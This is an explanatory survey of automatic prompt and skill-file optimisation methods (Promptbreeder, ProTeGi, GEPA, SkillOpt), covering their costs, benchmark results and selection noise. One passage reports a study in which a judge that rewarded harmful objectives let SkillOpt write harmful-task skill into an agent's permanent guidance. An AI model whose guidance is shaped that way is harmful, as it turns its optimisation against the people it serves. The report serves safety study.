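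The success rates show how often each operator produced a unit with a higher score than its parent on GSM8K:

| Operator | Higher score than parent |
|---|---|
| Zero-order hypermutation | 42% |
| Lineage-based mutation | 26% |
| First-order hypermutation | 23% |
| Rank and index mutation | 12.7% |
| Direct mutation | 12% |
| Basic estimation of distribution mutation | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian mutation | 6.3% |

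Some of these successes are probably luck. If a prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, an exact copy scored on a different 100 questions will score higher about 46% of the time. The chance is lower when the parent has just won a tournament, because its score is then likely to have been inflated by luck. The table's ranking of the operators may be correct, but we can't tell from it how many of the new prompts were really better.

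### What a run costs

Fernando and colleagues typically ran 50 units for 20 to 30 generations. Each generation scores every unit on 100 questions with two model calls per question, which gives the following estimate by arithmetic:

50 units × 100 questions × 2 calls = 10,000 calls per generation

A run therefore takes 200,000 to 300,000 calls. Writing the new prompts adds very few, since each generation replaces only 25 units. The appendix gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000 scorings per run, so the longest runs would need about 400,000 calls. That is about 20 times as many as the EvoPrompt run above and close to the 420,000 answers in a full run of OPRO.

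The scores are still noisy, with a standard error of four points at an accuracy of 80%. The program picks its final prompt by the highest of more than a thousand training scores, so noise can affect which prompt it picks. The published accuracies, however, come from separate test questions.

### Results on PaLM 2-L

Fernando and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 on PaLM 2-L, again using a version without instruction training. These are the results with no worked solutions in the prompt, next to those of the best competing prompt on the same model. Plan-and-Solve is a hand-written prompt that asks the model to make a plan and carry it out, and PS+ is a more detailed version.

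| Benchmark | Best competing prompt | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.2% (OPRO) | 83.9% |
| MultiArith | 97.7% (Plan-and-Solve) | 99.7% |
| SingleEq | 94.7% (PS+) | 96.4% |
| AddSub | 74.4% (PS+) | 87.8% |
| SVAMP | 86.3% (PS+) | 90.2% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 45.7% (APE) | 62.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9% (Plan-and-Solve) | 85.4% |
| StrategyQA | 50.1% (PS+) | 71.8% |

Promptbreeder's lead over OPRO on GSM8K is probably too large to be chance, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The OPRO figure matches the one Yang and colleagues published, so it probably comes from their own test. Promptbreeder can also use two prompts for each question, while OPRO uses one, though in this case one of the winning unit's two task-prompts was empty. The other was the single word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark.

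The large gain on StrategyQA may come partly from answers being in the right format. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. APE's prompt scored 38.4%, which suggests the scorer rejected many answers because they were neither "yes" nor "no". One of Promptbreeder's evolved prompts for this benchmark ends with an instruction to answer yes or no.

On ETHOS, a set of online comments for detecting hate speech, Promptbreeder scored 89%, compared with 80% for the one-line prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The evolved task-prompts are long: they define hate speech, list its typical features and include instructions to consider the target group and the context. A person asked to write detailed guidelines might have included much of this, so the result shows that Promptbreeder can improve on a one-line prompt, but not that it can beat a careful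 human writer.

Fernando and colleagues also evolved prompts together with worked solutions on the 24 simple tasks from the APE paper. They say that they matched or beat APE on 21, though APE's scores came from a different model. Promptbreeder did much worse on two tasks, scoring 7% against APE's 70% on rewriting sentences formally and 0% against 32% on finding what several things have in common. When prompts evolved together with worked solutions, the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense, because the solutions largely determined the score and there was little selection on the wording of the instructions.

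Promptbreeder seems to avoid APE's early plateau. On the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its training scores kept rising over 2,000 evaluations. But its final test accuracy was 65%, only two percentage points above APE's best.

### Which parts of Promptbreeder helped

To find out which parts mattered, Fernando and colleagues removed them one at a time and compared each reduced version with the full system, using smaller runs of ten units and 200 evaluations. Removing a part lowered the scores in nearly every case. The most useful part overall was rewriting the problem description at the start, which gives the population varied task-prompts. The one exception was on GSM8K, where the system did better when every unit started with the same mutation-prompt than when the program picked from the list of 56.

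These comparisons count how often the reduced version scored higher or lower than the full one, which says little about the size of the difference. A further experiment on ETHOS gives accuracies. Fernando and colleagues replaced the problem description with "Solve the Problem", so the search had to discover what the task was:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.6% |
| Without Lamarckian mutation | 64.6% |
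| Without varied starting task-prompts | 73.7% |
| Also without varied starting mutation-prompts | 70.4% |
| Also without hypermutation | 68.7% |

Lamarckian mutation mattered most here, although it had the lowest success rate on GSM8K. When the description is uninformative, correct solutions are the main clue to the task. Hypermutation added 1.7 points to the version without varied starting prompts, much less than the 7.9 points from varied starting task-prompts. The 1.7-point gain could be chance, since only one accuracy is given for each version.

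### Does Promptbreeder improve itself?

Fernando and colleagues call Promptbreeder "self-referential self-improvement". They compare a prompt to a program that the language model runs. When the model rewrites its task-prompts, it changes its own program, and when it rewrites its mutation-prompts, it changes how it makes those changes. They see this as a step towards open-ended systems that improve themselves through language, without changing their weights. They expect the gains to grow with larger models, but they tested only one model.

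Promptbreeder changes part of its own search method, but most of the system stays fixed, including the model's weights, the hyper-mutation-prompt H, the set of operators, the tournament and the fitness measure. A better task-prompt for arithmetic doesn't make the model better at writing prompts. One improvement can make the next easier only through the evolved material that later mutations use, mainly the mutation-prompts.

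Strong self-improvement would therefore require mutation-prompts to improve during a run, and there is little evidence that they do. Fernando and colleagues list six of the most successful mutation-prompts from a GSM8K run, with how often each produced a better task-prompt. The best, at 24.1%, is the hand-written H with one letter changed. Another, at 16.2%, is a seed from the starting list with one word changed, and two more repeat the hand-written phrase about 100 hints. Only two of the six look new, and they succeeded 17.8% and 10.0% of the time.

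The operators' success rates raise a similar doubt. Zero-order hypermutation did best, but it writes a new mutation-prompt from scratch and so can't build on earlier improvements. First-order hypermutation, which does build on them, succeeded about half as often. The benefit may therefore come more from varied mutation-prompts than from improving them over many generations. A more direct test would be to start a new search with the mutation-prompts from the end of a run and compare the results with those from the original list.

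Some evidence from outside prompting suggests that this kind of self-reference can help. In *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods*, Coward (2024) studied populations of learning systems in which both the training settings and the parameters controlling their mutation can mutate. Letting the highest-level parameter mutate itself made the results depend less on the initial settings. This suggests that self-reference can make up for a poor start, but the study tested numerical settings, not written instructions.

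Later comparisons with Promptbreeder may not test its self-referential part. The baseline called "PromptBreeder" in *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026), a study of system-prompt optimisation, picks at random from three fixed mutation instructions, which ask for a clearer prompt, more explicit reasoning or a shorter text. A method that beats this baseline hasn't necessarily beaten a system that evolves its own mutation-prompts.

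Fernando and colleagues warn that a model working repeatedly on its own output can drift away from the task or get stuck repeating similar text. When the population gets stuck, they put random characters in front of prompts, lower the fitness of prompts that resemble others, or vary how randomly the model writes. Gurkan and colleagues found convergence in programs, which suggests the danger is real. However, the 50 mutation instructions they tested were all paraphrases of one command. Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts contain very different instructions, which may protect it better from convergence.

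Fernando and colleagues also note that Promptbreeder never creates new ways to evaluate its prompts, and that it changes the content of the prompts but not the order in which the model uses them. Later work has relaxed the second limit. Huang and colleagues built a system for optimisation problems that keeps a graph of possible reasoning steps, adds steps that the search finds and removes those that keep doing badly. It did better than agents with fixed workflows on seven benchmarks, though people still set the measure of success.

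## How does GEPA use a record of failures to rewrite prompts?

Before GEPA's language model rewrites a prompt, it reads a record of the prompt's failures, which contains information that a score leaves out. A score of 60% doesn't show which questions the model using the prompt got wrong, or why. That model may have misunderstood the task, searched for the wrong document or given a correct answer in a format that the scorer rejected. Each of these faults needs a different change to the prompt.

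### ProTeGi and criticism in words

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients), an early method that used written criticism to guide the search. ProTeGi first runs a prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors. A language model receives the prompt with four of these errors at a time and describes faults in the prompt that could have caused them. It then edits the prompt to fix each fault. The program adds some paraphrases of the edited prompts, tests a sample of the results and keeps the best four for the next round.

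Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a "gradient". A numerical gradient points in the direction that increases the error, and gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way. Similarly, the criticism in ProTeGi describes the prompt's flaws, and the model edits the prompt to correct them. But a small enough step against a numerical gradient will reduce the error on the same data, while an edit based on a mistaken criticism may not help. ProTeGi also has no fixed step size, since the model determines how much of the prompt changes.

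To save on testing, ProTeGi treats the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in statistics known as a bandit problem. In one version, the program always tests the prompt p with the highest value of

Q(p) + c √( log t / N(p) )

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has run on, t counts the rounds of testing and c is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so a prompt that starts badly can get another chance. APE's early filtering drops such a prompt for good.

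The tests used an early-2023 version of GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks: detecting hate speech, fake news, Arabic sarcasm and attempts to make a model break its own rules. ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%. It beat an APE-style search, which made the same number of new prompts without any criticism, by only 3.9%. Most of the gain seems to come from trying many prompts, with a smaller part from the criticism. The published scores also appear to be those of the final prompt that did best on the 150 test examples, which would inflate them somewhat by chance.

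### One round of GEPA

Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA for systems with several modules, each with its own prompt. A question-answering system might have one module that writes search queries and another that summarises the documents it finds. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a full set of prompts for the system. The pool starts with a single candidate, and each round has six steps:

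1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Choose one of its modules, taking them in turn.
3. Run the parent on three training tasks, and save the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning along with written feedback on the results.
4. Have a language model read these records and write a new prompt for the module.
5. Run the system with the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard the new prompt unless the average score has gone up.
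6. Add the new candidate to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

Testing each revision on three tasks first limits the rollouts used on bad ones. With 300 validation tasks, as on HotpotQA, a rejected revision takes six rollouts and an accepted one takes 306. But with only three tasks, a revision can easily score higher by luck. If the old and new prompts each had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, the new one would score higher 34% of the time. The validation set gives a much better measure of these lucky revisions, but it uses many more rollouts. On HotpotQA with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA found its best prompts after 6,438 rollouts, only 737 of which were on training tasks.

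### Where the written feedback comes from

Many scoring programs produce useful text and then throw it away. A program that tests code, for example, may see the compiler's error messages but report only that the code failed. GEPA has the scorer return this text together with the score. Agrawal and colleagues used the following feedback on four of their benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Written feedback |
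|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several documents | Relevant documents it has not yet found |
| HoVer | Find the documents needed to check a claim | Correct documents found and still missing |
| IFBench | Obey exact constraints, such as answering only yes or no | Constraints met and broken |
| PUPA | Use an outside model without revealing private information | Separate scores for answer quality and privacy |

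The model that rewrites the prompt has instructions to work out a detailed task description from the records. It should also add any strategy it finds there that seems to work generally, and any specialised facts, because the system may not have those facts next time. GEPA's prompts therefore tend to be long and specific.

On HotpotQA, the module that writes the second search query started with the prompt "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA rewrote it for GPT-4.1 mini to explain that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, so the second should look for what is missing instead of repeating the question. In the prompt's example, the question is about the population of a region but the first search has found only a small parish, so the recommended query is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". GEPA could write this sort of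 advice because the feedback named the documents that the search had missed.

Some faults are hard to see in three records at a time. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave the optimiser a tool for writing code to analyse all the training errors together. On a benchmark for sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, this raised agreement with the correct labels from 0.79 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GEPA scored 0.82.

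### How GEPA chooses a parent

The obvious choice of parent is the candidate with the highest average score. When Agrawal and colleagues tried this, the search tended to find one improvement quickly and then spend the rest of its budget failing to improve on it. GEPA instead looks at which candidate does best on each validation task. Here is an example with three candidates and four tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Chance of selection |
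|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 3/4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1/4 |

B has the best score on tasks 1, 3 and 4, and C has the best score on task 2. If f(k) is the number of tasks on which candidate k has the best score, the chance of choosing k is

P(k) = f(k) / Σ f(j)

where the sum covers all the remaining candidates. This gives 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C. A is never chosen, although its mean is higher than C's, because another candidate beats it on every task.

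C does badly overall, but its prompt may contain an instruction that B lacks and that solves problems like task 2. If GEPA revises C, it can keep that instruction and fix the faults that hurt C on other tasks. A search that always revised B would have to rediscover the instruction. Specialists like C serve only as parents, though, because GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average.

GEPA's rule is stricter than the usual definition of a Pareto front, which contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A is on the front by this definition, because B does worse than A on task 2 and C does worse than A on the other three. GEPA still drops A, because it considers only candidates with the best score on at least one task. It then removes any that another candidate dominates.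 If a candidate D scored 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, it would tie with B for the best score on task 1, but GEPA would remove it because B does better on the other three.

This rule could discard a steady candidate like A in favour of one that did well on a single task by luck, since each candidate runs only once on each validation task. Ties are also common when answers are scored only as right or wrong, and if every candidate fails a task, they all count as best on it.

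The rule seems to help. On the four benchmarks in the table of feedback, GEPA averaged 61.3 with Qwen3 8B, compared with 54.9 when it always revised the candidate with the highest average. On IFBench, always revising that candidate gave a test score of 30.4, below the starting prompts' 36.9.

### Merging candidates

GEPA can also make a new candidate by combining modules from two existing ones. Suppose two candidates descend from the same ancestor, and one has a better prompt for writing search queries while the other has a better prompt for summarising documents. The merge step copies the improved prompt from each into a new candidate. If both have changed the same module, it takes the version from the candidate with the higher overall score. Unlike EvoPrompt's crossover, it never blends the text of two prompts.

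GEPA merges two candidates only if neither descends from the other, both score at least as well as their common ancestor, and at least one module has changed in only one of them. Few pairs meet these conditions, and Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run. Merging does not help a system with a single prompt.

Merging raised the average over the four benchmarks from 67.0 to 68.7 with GPT-4.1 mini, but lowered it from 61.3 to 57.6 with Qwen3 8B. The worst result was on IFBench with Qwen3 8B, where the score fell from 38.6 to 28.2, well below the starting prompts' score. Agrawal and colleagues used the same settings for both models and suggest that Qwen3 8B needed a different balance between merging and rewriting.

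### How a privacy prompt changed over several generations

PUPA tests whether a trusted model can get help from a more powerful outside model without passing on a user's private information. One module rewrites the user's query before sending it out, and another uses the reply to write the final answer. The score combines the quality of the answer with how little private information gets out. Agrawal and colleagues give these stages in the evolution of the first module's prompt:

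| Candidate | Score during the search | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3 | Two sentences asking for a request that protects privacy |
| 2 | 91.0 | Rules for removing or generalising names, dates, places and links, and for keeping the purpose of the query |
| 4 | 94.4 | Rules for particular cases, such as replacing a course code with "an interdisciplinary health minor" |
| 5 | 94.7 | Further rules on client names and contracts, and a warning not to obscure names only lightly |

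The step from candidate 0 to candidate 2 accounts for about 70% of the total gain in this table. Candidate 2's prompt mostly explains what counts as private and what information the outside model still needs, which the two original sentences left out. The later prompts add rules that evidently came from particular failures. The last gain, of 0.2 points, is too small to distinguish from noise on 111 validation tasks.

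The line of descent ends with candidate 11, which adds rules about system names and approximate dates. Its prompt includes a person's full name, apparently copied from a training query, as an example of what to remove. The rewriting model had instructions to save specific facts from the records, and following them put what looks like private information into a prompt meant to protect such information. The trusted model reads this prompt, so the name doesn't automatically reach the outside model, but anyone who shares the prompt also shares the name.

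The improvement carried over to test queries, where GEPA raised the PUPA score from 80.8 to 91.9 with Qwen3 8B and from 78.6 to 94.5 with GPT-4.1 mini.

### How GEPA compares with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a widely used version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which runs the model several times on each task and compares the scores within the group. If rollout i has score rᵢ, its advantage is

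Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the words in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. If every rollout in a group fails with the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. GEPA could still use a record of what went wrong in those rollouts to rewrite the prompt.

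The GRPO runs had 500 training steps, with four tasks per step and 12 rollouts per task, which makes 24,000 rollouts. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B:

| Benchmark | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 64.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
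| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 86.3 |

The first version of the paper, in 2025, covered only these four benchmarks and reported that GEPA beat GRPO by 10% on average. The February 2026 revision adds two mathematics benchmarks, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Agrawal and colleagues report an average lead of 6 percentage points across all six. The largest lead is the 19 points on HotpotQA, which the paper's own abstract rounds up to 20%.

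GRPO scored higher than GEPA on AIME-2025, 38% to 32%. The benchmark has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each one five times, so the gap is nine answers out of 150 and could be due to chance. GEPA's lead of 2.7 points on the 294 test tasks of IFBench could also be due to chance.

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts. But GRPO scored slightly lower there than the original model, so the comparison is with a training run that did not improve the model. GEPA needed about 11 times fewer rollouts on PUPA, and less than four times fewer on HotpotQA and HoVer. These counts also leave out the rollouts GEPA used after finding its best prompts, which a user can't identify until the search is over. GEPA's full budget averaged 3,936 rollouts over the six benchmarks, about a sixth of GRPO's.

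The comparison is reasonable evidence about what GEPA and GRPO can do with a few thousand tasks' worth of practice, though it may not be fair for other questions. GRPO had several times as many rollouts as GEPA, even without counting the ones it used for validation, which GEPA's total includes. Agrawal and colleagues tried several values for GRPO's main settings by hand. In most of the experiments they trained with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights, but GEPA had a similar lead on a simpler version of HoVer when they trained all the weights.

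The results are much weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning could achieve with more training. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so it may have needed better settings or a longer run. Agrawal and colleagues report that recent studies typically use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GEPA's feedback also identified the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. The ability to use such information is GEPA's main advantage, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of richer feedback from the benefit of changing prompts instead of weights.

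### How GEPA compares with MIPROv2

GEPA is more directly comparable with MIPROv2, because both methods change only prompts and had nearly the same number of rollouts. The main difference is that GEPA writes only instructions, while MIPROv2 also adds worked examples. GEPA scored higher on all four original benchmarks with both models, by an average of 6.2 points with Qwen3 8B and 7.3 points with GPT-4.1 mini. The abstract's figure of "over 10%" fits the largest leads, such as 11.1 points on PUPA and 12 points on AIME-2025, rather than these averages.

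GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include worked examples that take up a lot of space. Shorter prompts make every later use of the system cheaper. Earlier studies had often found that choosing good examples helped more than improving the instructions. Agrawal and colleagues think this has changed because newer models are better at following detailed instructions and reflecting on their own mistakes.

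### How SkillOpt edits an agent's skill file

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses similar feedback to improve an agent's skill file while keeping the agent's model and scaffold the same. At each step, the agent works through a batch of training tasks, and a separate optimiser model reads the records in small groups. The optimiser uses the failures to suggest missing rules and the successes to identify advice worth keeping.

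The optimiser proposes edits that each add, delete or replace a passage. It merges similar proposals, removes those that contradict each other or apply to only one example, and ranks the rest. SkillOpt then applies only the highest-ranked edits, up to a limit that by default starts high and falls during training. This limit acts like the learning rate in gradient descent, which sets the size of each step. ProTeGi had no equivalent. A complete rewrite could delete rules that already work and make it hard to tell which change affected the score.

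The program tests the edited file on a separate validation set and keeps it only if the score rises. Otherwise, it adds the edits to a list of failures, along with the drop in score they caused. It shows the optimiser this list for the rest of that pass through the training tasks, so that the optimiser can avoid proposing the same edits again. GEPA's basic algorithm keeps no such record.

At the end of each pass, SkillOpt runs the same tasks with the current file and the one from the previous pass. It sorts the tasks into those that improved, got worse, still fail or still succeed. The optimiser uses these groups to write longer-term advice in a part of the file that ordinary edits can't change. This advice also has to raise the validation score. The optimiser keeps separate notes on which kinds of edit tend to work, but these don't go into the finished file.

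The validation test protects only what the score measures. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) ran SkillOpt's released code with a judge that, on some tasks, counted completing a harmful objective as success. An edit that made the agent better at the harmful task could then pass the test and become part of the agent's permanent guidance.

Yang, Gong and colleagues compared SkillOpt with several other sources of skill files. These are some of their results for GPT-5.5 without an agent scaffold:

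| Benchmark | No skill file | Written by a person | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA (document images) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.6 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulation) | 83.6 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 95.5 |

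SkillOpt's average is 23.5 points higher than the average with no skill file, but files written by people already raise it by about 15 points. GEPA's average is almost the same as that of the human-written files. On spreadsheets, most of the gain came from having any competent guidance. SkillOpt's advantage is clearest in mathematics, where the best competing method scored 52.0.

SkillOpt had the best or joint-best score in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold. The finished files were short, at 300 to 2,000 tokens, and contained only one to four accepted edits. Some also worked outside the setting in which SkillOpt had trained them. A spreadsheet skill trained in OpenAI's coding agent Codex raised the score in Anthropic's Claude Code by 59.7 points.

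These results cast some doubt on GEPA's way of choosing parents. SkillOpt revises a single current file and accepts only improvements, much like the strategy that got stuck in GEPA's experiments, yet it beat GEPA in tests by SkillOpt's developers. SkillOpt's limited edits and list of failures may make up for the lack of a varied pool, or GEPA may do better with more tuning than SkillOpt's developers gave it. An independent study, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results for both methods. GEPA improved two newer open models on mathematics, but neither method improved them on HotpotQA.

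## Do the gains hold on new questions and newer models?

Some of a reported gain can be selection noise, which disappears on new questions. The amount depends on how many prompts the search compared, how many tasks it used, and how much the difference between two prompts varied from task to task.

### How large is selection noise?

Suppose a search tests k new prompts on the same n tasks, and none of them is really better than the starting prompt. On each task, subtract the starting prompt's score from the new prompt's score, and let σ be the standard deviation of these differences across tasks. The best of the k prompts will then appear to gain about

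(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

The first factor is the standard error of one comparison, and the second accounts for picking the best of k prompts. The number of prompts matters less than the number of tasks, since going from 9 prompts to 81 increases the noise by only about 40%.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra and colleagues applied this formula to a GEPA search on HotpotQA that compared nine prompts on 100 validation questions, with σ = 0.181:

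(0.181/√100) × √(2 ln 9) = 0.0181 × 2.10 ≈ 0.038

So a gain of about 3.8 points could be pure luck.

The formula assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent from prompt to prompt, and that k is large, but nine is too small. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for four prompts √(2 ln k) is 1.67, while the correct factor is 1.03. For nine prompts the correct factor is about 1.49, which lowers the estimated noise to 2.7 points. Giummarra and colleagues got a similar answer, a median of 2.6 points, from a simulation that gave the differences random signs and kept the best of nine simulated prompts.

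Independence is also doubtful, because rewrites of the same prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only about half of the error variance was specific to one rewrite and the rest was shared, which reduces the noise further. But the formula can understate the problem when most rewrites are harmful. If a rewrite is one standard error worse and the search accepts it by luck, it will appear about half a standard error better on average.

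These are the figures for all four of Giummarra and colleagues' searches with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Gains and noise are in points.

| Search | n | k | σ | Noise by formula | Noise in simulation (median) | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 0.181 | 3.8 | 2.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.323 | 7.9 | 5.9 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 0.240 | 8.3 | 6.2 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
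| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 0.231 | 3.4 | 1.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

The GEPA rows use a combined score, weighted 65% on correctness and 35% on answer format and completed calls. Only the last search had a validation gain larger than the gain chance produced in 95% of the simulations, and it was also the only one with a clear gain on the test questions.

A prompt can score much higher on validation questions and still do worse on test questions. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its HotpotQA validation score by 15.6 points, but its skill file lowered the test score by 3.2 points. An unusually low starting measurement may partly explain this, since the starting skill scored 0.620 during the search and the baseline prompt scored 0.822 on the test questions.

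### How much do searches overstate their own progress?

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in an experiment whose design and hypotheses they fixed in advance. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on the validation set. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and arithmetic (GSM8K). The final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the validation set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

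They also ran GEPA on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 validation questions, the gain on TREC was 38.8 points on the validation questions but 19.2 on held-out questions, and the gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points on the validation questions but 1.2 on held-out questions. With 256 validation questions, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's published results come from separate test questions, so this doesn't undermine them, but a developer shouldn't trust the score that GEPA displays during a search.

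A larger validation set gave a more accurate score but did not always lead to a better prompt. MIPROv2 gained 11.4 points on held-out TREC questions with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16. GEPA gained about the same with either set, probably because scoring each prompt on the smaller set took less compute, so GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts.

Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt didn't help either. Hu and Tang tried several, including one that chose a prompt on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, and none beat simple acceptance over whole runs. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports that, on one reasoning task, choosing the best of five variants on a validation set clearly helped, while using the same set to accept or reject a single variant had no significant effect. The validation set was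 useful there mainly because it let the search try more prompts.

Testing on held-out questions remains the most practical remedy. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and current prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias. However, a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as large as many reported gains.

Other studies vary widely in how much of the gain survived:

- In *SPLICE* (2026), a search on a five-label sentiment task raised validation accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%, but test accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.3%.
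- In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained 7.9 points on average in validation and 5.2 on test questions.
- In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks that shared no topics with the tasks in the search.

The deep-research search used only 24 validation tasks, so a real improvement can survive a very noisy selection process.

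### A test on two reasoning models

Giummarra and colleagues published their comparison of GEPA and SkillOpt in October 2026. They ran compressed versions of two open models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes to the prompts and skill files.

Each model answered the test questions under four conditions: with a one-line prompt, a version of that prompt evolved by GEPA, the one-line prompt plus a SkillOpt skill file, and a prompt written by a person. The test sets contained 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. HotpotQA scores are F1, which gives partial credit for getting some of the words right, and MATH-500 scores are the share of exactly correct answers.

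| Benchmark | Model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |

GEPA raised both models' mathematics scores, by 5.6 and 7.6 points. These gains and SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA remained significant after correction for eight comparisons, but SkillOpt's 3.6-point gain with Qwen on mathematics did not.

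Nothing beat the one-line prompt on HotpotQA by this measure. With Qwen, GEPA found no better prompt and returned its starting prompt, so the two scores are identical. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt scored below the one-line prompt after the edit that made answers wordier, for example "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211".

Each search ran only once, apart from a full repeat of the Qwen experiment, so the results give little evidence of how much GEPA or SkillOpt varies from run to run. The two benchmarks also had different search budgets and validation sets. Giummarra and colleagues suggest that GEPA may do better on mathematics because mathematical answers are easier to mark unambiguously, but the experiment can't establish this.

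### Better reasoning, better format or more completed calls?

Giummarra and colleagues distinguish three ways a prompt can raise a score. It can help the model solve problems it previously got wrong, help it turn its work into a complete answer in the form required for scoring, or help more calls finish before the server's time limit, since a call that times out scores zero.

DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500 came from finishing more answers and putting them in the right format. GEPA's prompt corrected 18 answers and spoiled four, a net gain of 14 out of 250. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally reached its 4,096-token limit without giving an answer. GEPA's prompt told it to output only the final answer in a box. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically correct but in the wrong form, such as "106" where the scorer required a degree sign. Giummarra and colleagues found no case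 where GEPA's prompt had clearly corrected faulty reasoning, although they couldn't see the reasoning in the 12 unfinished answers. The server returned a response to every call, so none of the gain came from fixing failed calls.

Qwen's gain is harder to classify. GEPA's prompt corrected 22 answers and made three correct ones wrong. One call timed out under each prompt, so the gain didn't come from more calls finishing. Without a similar check of the individual answers, it isn't clear how many of the 22 corrections involved better reasoning, especially since GEPA's prompt for Qwen also contained detailed rules about format and avoiding endless searches.

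SkillOpt's smaller gain with Qwen came even though nine calls timed out with the skill file and only one without it. On the problems where both calls finished, the skill file's advantage was 3.8 points. Again, there is no evidence about whether format or reasoning was responsible.

In the first Qwen experiment, GEPA's prompt gave 12 more correct answers than the one-line prompt but also had 14 fewer failed calls, so the whole gain could have come from calls that happened to finish. Giummarra and colleagues used the second experiment as their main result because it ran without interruption, though they chose it after seeing both.

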